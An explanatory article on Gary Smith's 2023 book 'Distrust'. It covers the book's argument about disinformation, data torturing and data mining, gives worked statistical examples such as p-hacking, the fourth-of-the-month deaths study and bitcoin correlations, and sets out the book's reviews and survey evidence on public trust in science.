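# Gary Smith's "Distrust" (2023): its argument, evidence and reception

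## The book and its argument

*Distrust: Big Data, Data-Torturing, and the Assault on Science* is a book for general readers by the economist Gary Smith, which Oxford University Press published on 23 March 2023. Smith argues that science is losing the public's trust, and that scientists created much of what is causing the loss. In his account, the internet spreads falsehoods about science to a huge audience, researchers manipulate their data to pass the statistical tests that should weed out weak findings, and large databases and fast computers make it easy to find meaningless patterns.

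Smith is the Fletcher Jones Professor of Economics at Pomona College in California. He took his doctorate at Yale, was an assistant professor there for seven years, and has written or co-written 15 books and more than 100 academic papers. According to Salon's short author biography, *Gary N. Smith*, his research is on financial markets, statistical reasoning and data mining, and often involves stock market anomalies and the misuse of data. *Distrust* follows *The AI Delusion* (2018) and two books written with Jay Cordes, *The 9 Pitfalls of Data Science* (2019) and *The Phantom Pattern Problem* (2020), which cover similar ground. In *Don't Trust What You Read (Except This, Of Course)*, the journalist Peter Coy counts Smith among the people who regularly find flaws in published research, along with the economist Deirdre McCloskey and the statistician Andrew Gelman.

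The publisher's page for *Distrust: Big Data, Data-Torturing, and the Assault on Science* lists an introduction and fifteen chapters in five parts. Part I has four chapters on disinformation, starting with belief in the paranormal and UFOs, then conspiracy theories about elites. Part II has three chapters on data torturing, including one on medicines that do not work as well as advertised. Part III has three on data mining, including one on attempts to beat the stock market. Part IV has two on artificial intelligence. Part V covers published results that other researchers cannot reproduce or replicate, and its last chapter sets out Smith's proposals for repairing the reputation of science.

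Smith argues largely by example, on subjects ranging from flying saucers to weight loss and bitcoin. David Wineberg (2023) observes in a reader's review that chapters close with a short section headed "The Irony". The irony is usually that people distrust scientists while enjoying what scientists have given them.

### From scientists' tools to public distrust

Smith opens the book by claiming that the assault on science has "three prongs", in a passage that the IET's *Book review: Distrust by Gary Smith* quotes. Each prong begins with something scientists made or insisted on and ends in a loss of trust, though the steps in between differ a good deal.

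Disinformation, the first prong, strictly means false claims spread to mislead, though Smith's examples also include sincerely held beliefs. In *Gary Smith's "Distrust"*, a blog post that reproduces page 99 of the book, Smith (2023) discusses the 1998 graduate school paper in which Larry Page and Sergey Brin described Google's search algorithm. Page and Brin recognized that anyone could publish anything on the web and that companies would manipulate search engines for profit, but they did not foresee manipulation for political ends. Smith likens the internet to a Frankenstein monster that has escaped its makers' control. His main example is that too many people distrusted and refused the safe and effective COVID-19 vaccines that scientists had developed.

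Smith uses "data torturing" to mean doing whatever it takes to make data support a conclusion the researcher already wants. In the Pomona College interview *What's Fueling Distrust in Science?*, he describes researchers who try one model after another, look at various subsets and throw out observations that do not fit. This part of his argument starts with a scientific tool, the significance test, which statisticians devised to keep chance results from passing as discoveries. When researchers' chances of publication depend on passing the test, they have a motive to keep adjusting the analysis until it passes.

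Smith uses "data mining" as a critical term for research that reverses the usual order. The miner searches data for patterns with no prior hypothesis, then either makes up a theory to fit them or maintains that a correlation needs no theory. Big data and powerful computers have made such searches easy, but they have also multiplied the coincidental patterns to be found, most of which disappear in fresh data.

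The last step of the argument is that when scientists report results that do not hold up, "we become increasingly skeptical of scientists". Smith (2023) writes this in *Torturing data to predict bitcoin prices*, an excerpt from the book on the website Retraction Watch.

In *External and internal threats to scientific credibility*, a review of the book for the journal *Metascience*, the philosopher Keith Raymond Harris (2023) divides these threats into external and internal ones. Disinformation is external because it comes mostly from people outside science, even if scientists built the network that carries it. Data torturing and data mining are internal because researchers themselves do them, often believing they are doing nothing wrong. Harris treats the fascination with artificial intelligence (AI) as a further factor, since inflated hopes for the technology are bound to end in disappointment.

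The external and internal threats damage science in different ways. A false story about a vaccine does harm when people believe it, while a false laboratory finding does harm when people stop believing it, either because another researcher has exposed it or because, as Harris notes, someone has put it into practice and it has failed. Exposing bad research, which is much of what Smith does, can therefore lower trust in the short run even though it improves the science. The remedies also depend on different people, since journals and universities can change what they reward but have little power over what circulates on social media. Harris does find one similarity: surprising claims spread further than dull ones, whether they come from a conspiracy theorist or from a weak study in a good journal.

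Smith's frequent co-author Jeffrey Funk reports in *Review of Distrust* that the book also blames governments' use of science to justify taxes, building codes and compulsory vaccines, which leads people who resent the rules to resent the science too. This cause of distrust doesn't fit neatly into any of the three prongs, and it can arise without anyone spreading falsehoods or torturing data. If it accounts for much of the hostility, better statistics would do little to reduce it.

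Smith calls disinformation "as old as the human race" but argues that social media have increased its speed and reach (quoted in the *Washington Post*'s review and reprinted in Mind Matters' *Gary Smith's New Book Reviewed in Washington Post*). Thomas Lumley, who holds the chair of biostatistics at the University of Auckland, writes in the *NZ Herald* that the book's many historical examples weaken the case for a specifically modern crisis, because the old errors look so much like the recent ones. The objection has some force. Smith's argument depends on bad studies having become more common and on the public having noticed them and trusting scientists less as a result, and a long list of bad studies cannot show either.

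### The statistics that the argument relies on

The internal threats involve a few statistical ideas, chiefly the p-value. Smith introduces it in *How (not) to deal with missing data*, another piece for Retraction Watch, through a dispute over tea nearly a century ago. Muriel Bristol, a colleague of the British statistician Ronald Fisher, refused a cup because Fisher had poured the milk in before the tea. Fisher doubted that anyone could taste the difference. He gave Bristol eight cups to judge, half of them with the milk in first, and she identified all eight correctly. Fisher calculated that someone guessing at random would do as well 1.4% of the time.

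The 1.4% comes from counting the ways to choose four cups out of eight. There are 70, and only one picks out exactly the four with milk in first, so a guesser who knows that the cups divide evenly has one chance in 70 of a perfect score. That is the p-value of Bristol's result, meaning the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect (here, if Bristol could not taste any difference). If Bristol had mixed up one cup of each kind and so got six right, the p-value would also have included the chance of a better score. Sixteen of the 70 choices give six right and one gives a perfect score, so the p-value would have been 17 in 70, or about 24%, which is weak evidence that Bristol could taste a difference.

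The p-value of 1.4% is the probability that Bristol would have done at least this well if she had been guessing, not the probability that she was guessing. To estimate how likely it is that she really had the skill, one would also need some idea of how plausible the skill was before the test. Funk's review defines the p-value as the probability of the observed results "even if the hypothesis is wrong". This definition is loose because it leaves out more extreme results, and because a hypothesis can be wrong in many ways, whereas the calculation assumes specifically that there is no effect.

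Fisher saw that the same reasoning would work for agricultural experiments, and he recommended a cutoff of 5%. Smith quotes his advice to "ignore entirely all results which fail to reach this level". The recommendation became the norm, and researchers call a result below the cutoff statistically significant. There is no mathematical reason to choose 5% in particular. Even when everyone is honest, about one in twenty tests of effects that do not exist will pass the cutoff, and these results are called false positives.

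Smith objects to how the 0.05 cutoff changed researchers' behaviour. Researchers who do not want their work ignored, he writes, "strive mightily" to get their p-values below it. The technical term closest to data torturing is p-hacking, which means varying the analysis until the p-value falls below the cutoff. HARKing, short for hypothesizing after the results are known, means finding a pattern and then presenting the hypothesis as if it had come before the data. According to Wineberg, Smith uses Goodhart's law to explain the general problem. The law says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

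A second complaint, which applies even to results that nobody has tampered with, is that statistical significance does not measure the size or importance of an effect. If a coin comes up heads 20,200 times in 40,000 tosses, the p-value is just under 5% and the result counts as significant, although 50.5% heads is too small a bias to matter for almost any purpose. A coin that shows 59 heads in 100 tosses may well have a much larger bias, but its p-value is about 9%, so the result is not significant. With enough data, almost any trivial effect will be significant. McCloskey calls what the test leaves out "oomph". Funk reports that Smith describes papers in which effects of less than 1% were accepted as findings solely because of their p-values. Funk also cites a survey of empirical articles in the *American Economic Review*, a leading economics journal, which found that 70% of those from the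 1980s and 82% of those from the 1990s did not distinguish statistical significance from real-world impact.

Part V of the book depends on a further distinction, between reproducibility and replication. A finding is reproducible if other people get the reported result from the original data, and it replicates if they get a consistent result from fresh data. The important case for Smith is a tortured study that is reproducible but does not replicate. Anyone who runs the same analysis on the same selected data will get the same p-value, and only fresh data will show that there was no real effect. Researchers who search existing data can apply a similar safeguard, the out-of-sample test, by checking a pattern against data they did not use to find it.

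Reproducibility checks catch other faults, such as calculation errors and sometimes invented data. According to Funk, the book's examples include studies that presented hydroxychloroquine and ivermectin as cures for COVID-19. Outside investigators found that the data were fabricated, and journals retracted some of the papers. Retractions have risen from almost none to 0.07% of published papers. Many papers are never checked this way because most authors still do not post their data, even in journals such as *Science*.

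### How reviewers received it

Most reviewers liked the book. The *Washington Post* said its lessons "are very much needed" and approved of its proposals to support replication research, teach statistical literacy and prioritize studies that set out their plans in advance. The IET's reviewer found the diagnosis convincing. *Library Journal* recommended the book to admirers of Malcolm Gladwell but ranked the section on data torturing as the hardest to understand. That is awkward for a popular book, since data torturing is the subject on which general readers most need a guide. Lumley called the book readable and compared it to Ben Goldacre's *Bad Science*, but expected people who follow debates about research practice to know many of the stories already. He also thought its treatment of data mining was unfair.

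Funk's warm review deserves less weight because Funk has written many papers on AI with Smith, and because it appeared on Mind Matters, a site to which Smith often contributes. The book summarises some of those papers, so Funk skips the AI chapters.

The most pointed criticism came from an otherwise enthusiastic *Nature* review, which called the book a "veritable page-turner". According to Horizons' *Research causes disinformation*, the reviewer regretted the lack of scholarly references and held that a book on disinformation should "religiously cite its sources". The omission matters because Smith asks readers to stop taking published claims on trust, yet without references they have to take many of his own claims on trust.

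In the chapter on the "post-fact world", Smith says that *The Sun*, a British tabloid, has long carried a disclaimer telling readers to suspend belief for the sake of enjoyment. In a review of *Distrust*, the science writer Brian Clegg (2023) points out that the disclaimer came from *Sun*, a defunct American supermarket tabloid with no connection to the British paper. Smith advises readers to be suspicious of claims that look doubtful, but this advice works only as well as the reader's background knowledge. Smith evidently saw no reason to doubt the claim about *The Sun*, which looked doubtful at once to a British reader. Citing the newspaper itself would probably have exposed the mistake before publication.

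Clegg gave the book three stars. He thought the subject was important and the chapters on reproducibility and replication were excellent, but found the tone too jaunty and the organisation loose. The chapter on elite conspiracies mixes false theories with real episodes, including the Pentagon Papers, without telling the reader which is which. That is a serious lapse in a book about telling true claims from false ones, and Clegg suggested that a more forceful editor would have helped.

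Harris's review in *Metascience* is the most searching of the favourable reviews. He calls the book "strikingly readable" and a useful guide to spotting bogus scientific claims, but thinks Smith accepts some survey figures too readily and oversimplifies the failings of AI. His larger reservation is that Parts II and III, read by themselves, make contemporary science look worse than it is. He argues that individual findings may be unreliable, but testing and retesting still sort the sound ones from the rest. He largely agrees with Smith, however, that the profession often rewards people who torture data more than the people who check their work.

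## How data torturing and data mining produce false findings

### How p-hacking works

The one-in-twenty risk of a false positive applies to a single test, and each further test raises the overall risk. When an effect doesn't exist, each test for it has a 95% chance of correctly giving a negative result. If k such tests are independent, the chance that they all come out negative is 0.95^k, so the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^k. That is 23% for five tests, 51% for 14 and 64% for 20.

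Researchers can easily run extra tests by dividing their data into subgroups. In Funk's description of Smith's book, a p-hacker starts with all the data and then compares males with females, adults with children, and one age cutoff with another. Splitting a drug trial by sex and into two age groups gives nine groups to test: everyone, each sex, each age group and the four combinations. Separating smokers from non-smokers as well raises the number to 27. Because these groups overlap, their results are not independent and the formula overstates the chance of a false positive, but that chance is still far above 5%. Readers who see only the one group in which the drug "worked" cannot take the other 26 tests into account.

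Another method, which Harris mentions in describing the book, is to stop a study as soon as the result becomes significant. Although more data are normally a good thing, this practice produces more false positives because the p-value moves up and down as data come in, and a researcher who keeps checking has many chances to find it below the cutoff. A researcher who stops at the first significant result will get a false positive about 14% of the time with five evenly spaced checks, and about 19% of the time with ten.

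Dropping inconvenient data can have the same effect. The coin that showed 59 heads in 100 tosses missed significance, with a p-value of about 9%. Suppose the experimenter then decides that the first five tosses, four of which were tails, were only practice. Dropping them leaves 58 heads in 95 tosses and a p-value of about 4%, which counts as significant. The experimenter may even believe this plausible excuse, but would probably not have thought of it if the practice tosses had been heads.

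In *Torturing Data in the Name of Nonsense*, an article for *Skeptic* magazine, Smith describes a study of whether people's initials affect how long they live. The researchers reported that men with positive initials, such as ACE, lived 4.5 years longer than men with neutral ones, and that men with negative initials lived 2.8 years less. Smith noticed that the negative list included DUD but not DUM, and HOG but not FAT, and suspected that the researchers had chosen the labels to fit the data. They had also compared people who died in the same year instead of people born in the same year, a mistake that could produce a false finding even without data torturing. If negative initials have become more common over time, people who have them and die in a given year will tend to be younger, even if initials have no effect.

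### Deaths on the fourth of the month

In 2001 David Phillips and colleagues reported in the *British Medical Journal* that Chinese and Japanese Americans were unusually likely to die of heart disease on the fourth of the month. The words for "four" and "death" sound alike in Mandarin, Cantonese and Japanese, and Phillips's team proposed that fear of the date caused the extra deaths. They called this the Baskerville effect, after the Sherlock Holmes novel in which a man dies of fright.

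Pacific Standard's *Can You Die From Fright?* describes a study that compared the death certificates of 209,908 Chinese and Japanese Americans from 1973 to 1998 with those of about 47 million white Americans. Cardiac deaths among the Chinese and Japanese Americans were 7.3% above the expected level on the fourth of the month, and 27% above it in California. White Americans showed no significant peak on that day.

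Smith replied in the same journal in 2002. According to McGill Office for Science and Society's *The Number Four Kills Again… Or Does It?*, he pointed out that the team had counted deaths under only 5 of the 36 codes for heart disease in the standard international classification, though Phillips had used all 36 in two earlier studies of the timing of deaths. Under the other 31 codes, there were no more deaths on the fourth than on the third or fifth. In the *Skeptic* article, Smith reports that among Chinese and Japanese Californians who died of coronary disease on one of those three days, 33.9% died on the fourth, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. Deaths on the fourth were less than 3% above the average for the third and fifth, far below 27%.

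The team may have had a medical reason for choosing these codes, since 410 to 414 form a natural group covering heart attacks, angina and related conditions. But the size of the peak depended on that choice, and the team had chosen differently before.

The result also depended on which days the researchers compared. Phillips's team compared the fourth of the month with the rest of the first week, but deaths among all Americans rise in that week, and the pattern of that rise could create or exaggerate a peak. Smith chose to compare the fourth with the days on either side. This was also a choice, but a better one, because neighbouring days share most of the general rise.

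When Smith counted deaths under the same five codes for 1969–88 and 1999–2001, the peak disappeared. Sixteen of those years overlap with the original study, so this was only partly a test on new data. The result is still hard to reconcile with a lasting superstition, which should have caused deaths in the 1970s too. Smith also found no link between the fourth of the month and accidents or suicides, although someone who dreads a date might well behave differently on it.

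A cleaner test came from Hong Kong, where most people speak Cantonese and many high-rise buildings have no fourth floor. Panesar, Chan and colleagues (2003), in *Is four a deadly number for the Chinese?*, examined 17,346 cardiac deaths there from 1995 to 2000, using the same five codes. They added the 14th and 24th to the 4th, which have even worse associations in Cantonese, and repeated the analysis with the Chinese lunar calendar. The unlucky days averaged 577 deaths and the others 588 in one calendar, and 575 and 572 in the other. Neither difference was close to significant. The margins of error allow an excess of perhaps 3% to 5% on the three unlucky days together, so a tiny effect remains possible, but not one close to the Californian figure.

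### Bitcoin and 810 correlations

Smith's bitcoin example is a study by the Yale economist Aleh Tsyvinski and Yukun Liu, then a graduate student. In Mind Matters' *Computers Excel at Finding Temporary Patterns*, Smith counts 810 correlations they calculated between bitcoin returns and other variables, including crude oil prices and beer company shares. They treated a correlation as significant if its p-value was below 10%, double the usual cutoff. At that level, 810 unrelated variables would produce about 81 significant correlations by chance, but Liu and Tsyvinski found 63.

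Smith and Owen Rosebeck then tested the 63 correlations on the 14 months after the study ended. Seven were still significant with the same sign. In five of them, bitcoin returns predicted Google searches for "bitcoin", which makes sense because people look up an asset when its price is moving. Only two of the other 58 passed the test, one of them a negative correlation with the shares of companies that make paperboard boxes. A meaningless correlation has about a 5% chance of being significant again with the same sign, so about three of the 58 would be expected to pass by chance.

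When Smith and Rosebeck submitted their results to a journal, a referee said they should also have tested the 747 correlations that were not significant the first time. Smith cites this as proof that researchers care more about significance than about truth. The referee's stated reason was poor, since a correlation that appears only in the second period is not a discovery. But the extra tests would have provided a useful baseline. If the rejected correlations had done as well on fresh data as the selected ones, that would have shown directly that the selection was worthless.

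Smith's comparison of 63 with 81 damages the study less than he implies. Liu and Tsyvinski (2018), in *Risks and Returns of Cryptocurrency*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, asked whether cryptocurrencies behave like stocks, currencies or precious metals. They concluded that cryptocurrencies do not, and if that is right, a long list of weak correlations is unsurprising. Smith's criticism applies much better to the last part of the paper, where Liu and Tsyvinski built an index of how the shares of 354 American and 137 Chinese industries move with cryptocurrencies. They suggested that the index might show which industries the technology would help or disrupt. With 491 industries and a 10% cutoff, we would expect about 49 significant results by chance alone.

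Their main positive claims were about momentum and investor attention. A day of unusually high bitcoin returns (one standard deviation above average) predicted a return 0.33% higher the next day. A similar rise in Google searches predicted a 2.3% higher return two weeks ahead, and a rise in Twitter posts predicted 2.5% over the next week. Smith considers the attention results tortured. The researchers compared searches with the previous four weeks and looked up to seven weeks ahead, and he infers that they tried other combinations that worked less well. His suspicion is reasonable but unproven. He has better evidence from the following year, when none of the ten search and Twitter correlations that had looked promising was of any use.

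One year is a short test, however. Weekly bitcoin returns in the original data had a standard deviation of almost 17%, so even if the Twitter effect were real and as large as the 2.5% Liu and Tsyvinski estimated, 52 weeks of data would show it at the 10% cutoff less than a third of the time. Ten failures together are more persuasive than one, but these ten overlap so much that they amount to far fewer than ten separate tests.

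Smith also argues from theory that economic data cannot explain Bitcoin's price, because Bitcoin pays its owner no income and its price moves on "fear, greed, and manipulation". But if greed moves the price, it is sensible to test whether a measure of public excitement predicts it. Liu and Tsyvinski also had precedents for both ideas in earlier research on momentum and on Google searches as a measure of investors' attention. This part of their paper therefore had a hypothesis behind it, whatever was wrong with their choice of weeks.

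The working paper had not been peer reviewed. *Risks and Returns of Cryptocurrency* (Liu and Tsyvinski 2021), the peer-reviewed version, came out in the *Review of Financial Studies* two years before Smith's book. Its abstract kept the claims about momentum and attention but no longer mentioned the industry index. Researchers still disagree about momentum, and *Time Series and Cross Sectional Momentum in the Cryptocurrency Market* cites studies on both sides. In a doctoral thesis, Sanhueza (2026) complains that nobody had yet compared 141 proposed predictors of bitcoin returns on the same terms, and tests them all on data up to April 2025. Smith had good grounds for doubting the attention results, but calling them "a fantasy fueled by data torturing" goes beyond what one year of data can support.

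### Whether data mining can be made reliable

Smith argues that data mining is generally unreliable because a large search makes so many comparisons that most of the patterns it finds will be coincidences. Lumley (2023), in *Author’s controversial remedies for the disinformation crisis*, accepts that large searches make many comparisons but says the conclusion "does not follow", because statisticians know how to control false positives.

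The simplest control is to divide the cutoff by the number of tests, which statisticians call the Bonferroni correction. For 810 tests, 0.05 becomes 0.05/810, or about 0.00006. Each test of a nonexistent effect then has a 0.006% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of the 810 passes is at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. The correction also makes real effects harder to detect, because a result must lie about four standard errors from zero instead of two. Reaching that threshold takes roughly four times as much data for the same effect. Geneticists who search the whole genome customarily use an even stricter cutoff of 0.00000005, equivalent to correcting for a million tests.

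The correction works only if researchers say how many tests they ran. Liu and Tsyvinski did, so any reader can apply a stricter cutoff to their results, and Smith gives them credit for this. If a data torturer runs 30 tests and reports only one, readers can't make the correction. Lumley's defence therefore applies to open data mining but not to data torturing.

Out-of-sample testing is the other safeguard. Harris cites a 2020 article in which Smith accepts that it can partly correct for the misleading patterns that data mining produces. But when many patterns are tested, a few will pass by luck, as the paperboard correlation did, and a researcher who keeps adjusting a model until it passes is no longer testing it on fresh data.

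Lumley's example of successful data mining is a family of cholesterol drugs that block the protein PCSK9. Lumley says researchers found this target by testing across the entire genomes of people with unusually high and low cholesterol, using algorithms that used no knowledge of heart disease. But earlier findings guided the search. Marianne Abifadel and colleagues, who identified the gene's role in 2003, studied French families with inherited high cholesterol. Geneticists had already traced the cause to one stretch of chromosome 1, and the team looked for mutations in the genes there. In 2005 Jonathan Cohen and colleagues examined that gene specifically, reasoning that if some mutations raise cholesterol, others that disable the gene should lower it. About 2% of the Black Americans they studied had such mutations, and the carriers' LDL cholesterol was about 40% lower.

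The first step was a search with no particular gene in mind, and the second tested a specific prediction on different people. The example still counts against a blanket rule that theory must come before data. Lumley expects some to reply that looking for genetic causes of high cholesterol was sensible from the start, but he says this makes the line between good and bad data mining "quite fuzzy". The line is fuzzy if it depends on how sensible a search looks beforehand. A firmer test is whether anyone checked the result on new data before relying on it, as the PCSK9 researchers did.

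### How often findings replicate

Smith cites a survey by *Nature* in which more than 70% of researchers said they had tried and failed to reproduce another scientist's experiment. A single failure in a whole career was enough for a yes, so projects that repeat many studies and count the results are more informative. In the best known of these, from 2015, a large team of psychologists repeated 100 published studies. Significant results appeared in 97% of the originals but only 36% of the repeats.

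More recent projects have also found high failure rates. In 2025 the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative reported repeating several dozen laboratory experiments in biology, with a success rate between 15% and 45%, depending on the criterion. In 2026 researchers in SCORE, a programme funded by the American defence research agency DARPA, reported that about half of the 164 social science papers they retested held up. The projects covered different fields and chose studies in different ways, so these rates don't show whether science is getting better or worse.

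They also don't show how much data torturing goes on, because honest research produces false findings too. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, and their studies are large enough to detect a real effect half the time. They will get 50 true positives and, from the 900 false hypotheses, 45 false positives, so nearly half of their significant findings will be wrong although nobody has cheated. Now suppose they all check their data five times during the study, which raises the false-positive rate from 5% to 14%. They will get 126 false positives, and most of their significant findings will be wrong even if they detect every real effect. Data torturing makes the problem much worse, but ending it would not bring replication rates close to 100%, especially in fields that test many unlikely hypotheses with small samples.

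### Smith's remedies for research

Smith's most direct proposal is to end the reward for p-hacking by "removing statistical significance as a hurdle for publication". Researchers would still report p-values, but journals would also publish careful studies of important questions that found nothing statistically significant. Smith also wants researchers to share their data and wants institutions to reward replications, and he suggests universities might require a replication for a PhD. Lumley calls Smith's research remedies reasonable and notes that many have long been standard advice, though researchers don't follow them as much as they should.

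The best evidence for dropping the statistical significance hurdle comes from registered reports. In this format, a journal reviews the question and methods before the researchers collect data, and promises to publish whatever they find. In a 2021 comparison of psychology papers by Anne Scheel and colleagues, 96% of the ordinary papers confirmed their first hypothesis, but only 44% of the registered reports did. Some of the gap may exist because researchers choose the format for riskier ideas, but it is so large that selective reporting probably explains much of it.

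In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reviewed large heart disease trials funded by the US government. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. From 2000, when researchers had to name that outcome publicly in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Treatments may also have become harder to improve on, so the new requirement may not explain the whole drop.

Data sharing works less well when it depends on goodwill. In 2022 Mirko Gabelica and colleagues requested the data for nearly 1,800 papers whose authors had promised to provide it on request, and 93% of those authors either did not answer or declined. A journal can avoid this problem by requiring authors to post their data before publication. Outsiders can then rerun the analysis and try others, but they still cannot see observations that the authors left out of the file.

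Requiring PhD students to replicate studies would produce many replications at little cost and teach students how fragile results can be. But it would also assign the work to the people with the smallest budgets and the most to lose by contradicting senior colleagues, and a small replication that fails proves little. Funk mainly complains that Smith does not address the pressure to publish or perish, which will keep favouring new findings over checks on old ones as long as universities count papers when they hire and promote.

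## Online disinformation and public trust in science

### From online falsehoods to distrust of scientists

Disinformation is the external threat in Smith's argument, and reforming research would do little about it. His examples start with magic tricks, tests of extrasensory perception and UFOs. Harris explains that when people who believe in the paranormal hear scientists dismiss it, they begin to doubt that scientists are competent or honest.

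The internet gives such doubts an audience. Smith's examples include the claims that the Earth is flat, that school shootings are "false-flag operations" and that Bill Gates planned the pandemic to put microchips in vaccines. Lumley agrees that people can now easily find others who think like them, but adds that this helps blacksmiths, sourdough bakers and queer teenagers as well as Covid deniers and neo-Nazis.

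The book's most alarming case is Pizzagate, a false story from 2016 that Hillary Clinton was running a paedophile ring from a pizzeria in Washington. A man who believed it went there with a rifle and fired shots. The story grew into QAnon, a much broader conspiracy theory. Funk cites a 2021 survey in which 16% of respondents agreed that Satan-worshipping paedophiles control much of America.

Pizzagate and QAnon are mostly about politicians, though, and someone could believe both and still trust scientists. Smith's argument therefore also requires distrust of the powerful to extend to scientists. In the Pomona College interview he says the internet magnifies "distrust of elites in general and scientists in particular". According to Funk, he also argues that science gave businesses and governments the tools they use to spy on people.

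The evidence for this step is mixed. Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, found no reliable link between a country's trust in its government and its trust in scientists. They suggest that where governments seem corrupt, people may see scientists as a trustworthy alternative. The study compares whole countries, so the two kinds of distrust could still go together in individuals. But many Americans evidently separate them. SSRS's *Americans more confident in career scientists at U.S. health agencies than leaders* (2026) reports a survey in which 1,650 adults had significantly more confidence in the agencies' career scientists than in the agencies' leaders.

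Smith also claims that false stories spread faster than true ones. *Library Journal*'s reviewer says he demonstrates this with examples such as "birds aren't real", a satirical conspiracy theory from 2017, but a few chosen examples cannot establish a general rule. Soroush Vosoughi and colleagues provided better evidence in 2018. They traced about 126,000 stories on Twitter and found that users were 70% more likely to retweet the false ones. However, their sample contained only stories that fact-checkers had investigated, which excludes most true news.

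### What polls about strange beliefs measure

Smith relies heavily on polls to show that people have come to believe falsehoods. He cites a figure suggesting that about 4% of Americans believe lizard people run the government. Harris thinks Smith accepts this figure too readily, because some respondents were probably joking. If 3% of respondents tick "yes" for fun or without reading the question, a poll will show 3% support for a belief that nobody holds.

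Harris cites an article about a similar case from the pandemic, when 4% of Americans in one survey said they had drunk or gargled diluted bleach. Researchers repeated the survey with checks for careless and mischievous answers, and found that people who failed those checks accounted for nearly all the reports of drinking or gargling bleach. Joke answers matter much less for a figure like QAnon's 16%.

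Harris's other objection, that some people endorse a claim to show which side they are on, whether or not they believe it, does apply to larger figures. In one study Harris cites, Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed Americans unlabelled photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's 2009 inauguration and Donald Trump's in 2017, and asked which showed more people. Trump's crowd was plainly smaller, but 15% of Trump voters chose it, compared with 2% of Clinton voters. Many of those Trump voters were probably expressing support rather than reporting what they saw. Smith's figures on COVID-19 conspiracy theories, which were especially popular among Republicans, may include similar answers.

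These numbers vary widely from poll to poll. Funk reports polls in which 20% to 30% of British, American and Russian adults said the moon landing was staged, but only 6% of Americans said so in a 1999 Gallup poll and a 2019 Ipsos poll. Smith was similarly uncritical when he attributed an American tabloid's disclaimer to the British *Sun*, the mistake Clegg caught.

The two 6% results also support Lumley's doubt about a specifically modern crisis, since social media arrived in the twenty years between them. In 2022, Joseph Uscinski and colleagues repeated old poll questions about dozens of conspiracy theories and found no general rise in belief among Americans. Social media may have made conspiracy theorists more visible and better organised without increasing their number.

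### Whether trust in science has fallen

Public trust in scientists has fallen in the United States since 2020, though most people still trust them. In *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?*, Kennedy and Kikuchi (2026) report an October 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 5,111 adults, in which 77% were at least fairly confident that scientists act in the public's best interests. The figure was 87% in April 2020 and reached a low of 73% in 2023.

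Nearly all of the change was among Republicans and people who lean Republican. Their confidence fell from 85% in April 2020 to 63% in December 2021 and has since stayed roughly level, at 65% in the latest survey. Democrats' confidence was 91% in April 2020 and 90% in 2025.

The size of the fall depends on the starting date, because trust was unusually high early in the pandemic. In Pew's longer record for medical scientists, the share with at least a fair amount of confidence in them was 84% in 2016, 89% in April 2020 and 79% in 2025 (Pew Research Center, 2026). That is a fall of 10 percentage points from April 2020, but 5 from 2016. The share with "a great deal" of confidence was higher in 2025 (29%) than in 2016 (24%).

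Social media alone can't explain this pattern, since Democrats use it too. It could still be part of the explanation if vaccine falsehoods reached mainly Republicans, or if Republicans were more likely to accept them. But lockdowns, mask rules and vaccine mandates came in the same months. In Pearson (2026), *The surprising truth about trust in science*, a feature in *Nature*, the communication researcher Kathleen Hall Jamieson argues that people often object to the policies that follow from science, not to the science itself. This is close to the resentment of rules that Funk finds in Smith's book, and it can arise without disinformation.

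Pearson also reports that confidence in police officers, business leaders and elected officials fell over the same period, which makes the drop for science look less specific to science. The political scientist James Druckman, also cited by Pearson, attributes part of the party gap to people changing parties, as religious voters, who tend to trust science less, moved towards the Republicans and graduates towards the Democrats. These moves would widen the gap without changing the national total, so they cannot account for the ten-point drop in 2020 and 2021.

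The most detailed study of trust in scientists outside the United States is by Cologna and colleagues, who gave the same questionnaire to 71,922 people in 68 countries between November 2022 and August 2023. They used twelve questions about scientists' competence, honesty, goodwill and openness to give each person a trust score from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). The average was 3.62, and no country's average was low. People rated scientists highest on competence (4.02) and lowest on openness to other views (3.33). Conservatives trusted scientists less in the United States and several other Western countries, but in most countries trust had no clear link with politics.

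Cologna's team concluded that there was no widespread lack of trust. But they surveyed each country only once, so they could not say whether trust was falling. They also ran the survey almost entirely online and, in India and several African countries, in English or French, so educated people were probably overrepresented.

More recent figures do show a fall in trust. Wellcome (2026), a British charitable foundation, surveyed more than 140,000 people in 140 countries for its Global Monitor. Salisbury (2026), in *Around the World, Trust in Science Is Falling*, reports that 77% of people trusted science at least to some extent in 2018 and 80% did in 2020, but only 72% did in the new survey. The share with little or no trust had been steady at 13% but rose to 19%. Smith was therefore right that trust was under pressure, although a large majority of people still trust science at least to some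 extent.

It is less clear that Smith was right about the reason. Of people who were comfortable on their income, 39% trusted science "a lot", compared with 20% of those who were struggling. Poorer people may see more disinformation, but they also have more reason to feel that science does little for them. In the United States, where many of Smith's examples come from, 52% of people trusted science a lot, twice the global share of 26%.

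The trend looks worse in Britain. Pearson cites a survey in which the share trusting science "a lot" fell from 63% in 2020 to 34% in 2026. According to Research Agenda's *Data* (2026), another survey, of 4,262 British adults, found that trust depended less on judgements of scientists' expertise than on whether people felt scientists were "on the side of people like them". Correcting false claims would do little to persuade people that scientists are on their side.

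### Whether failed replications lower trust

Smith also attributes public distrust of science to threats from within it, including bad research. If he is right, people who learn about bad research should trust science less. The psychologists Farid Anvari and Daniël Lakens tested this directly in 2018 by dividing 1,129 people, mostly Europeans, into four groups. One group read about failed replications in psychology. Another also read about questionable research practices such as p-hacking, and a third read about both and about proposed reforms. The control group read none of this.

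All three informed groups trusted past psychological research less than the control group did. Reading about reforms did not help, and the group that read about them was the only one that also trusted future research less than the control group, though it did not differ significantly from the other informed groups. In 2020, Tobias Wingen and colleagues confirmed that news of low replication rates lowers trust in psychology. They then tried telling people about greater transparency, innocent explanations for the failures, and replication rates that had since recovered. None of these detectably restored trust, although the samples were too small to rule out a modest benefit.

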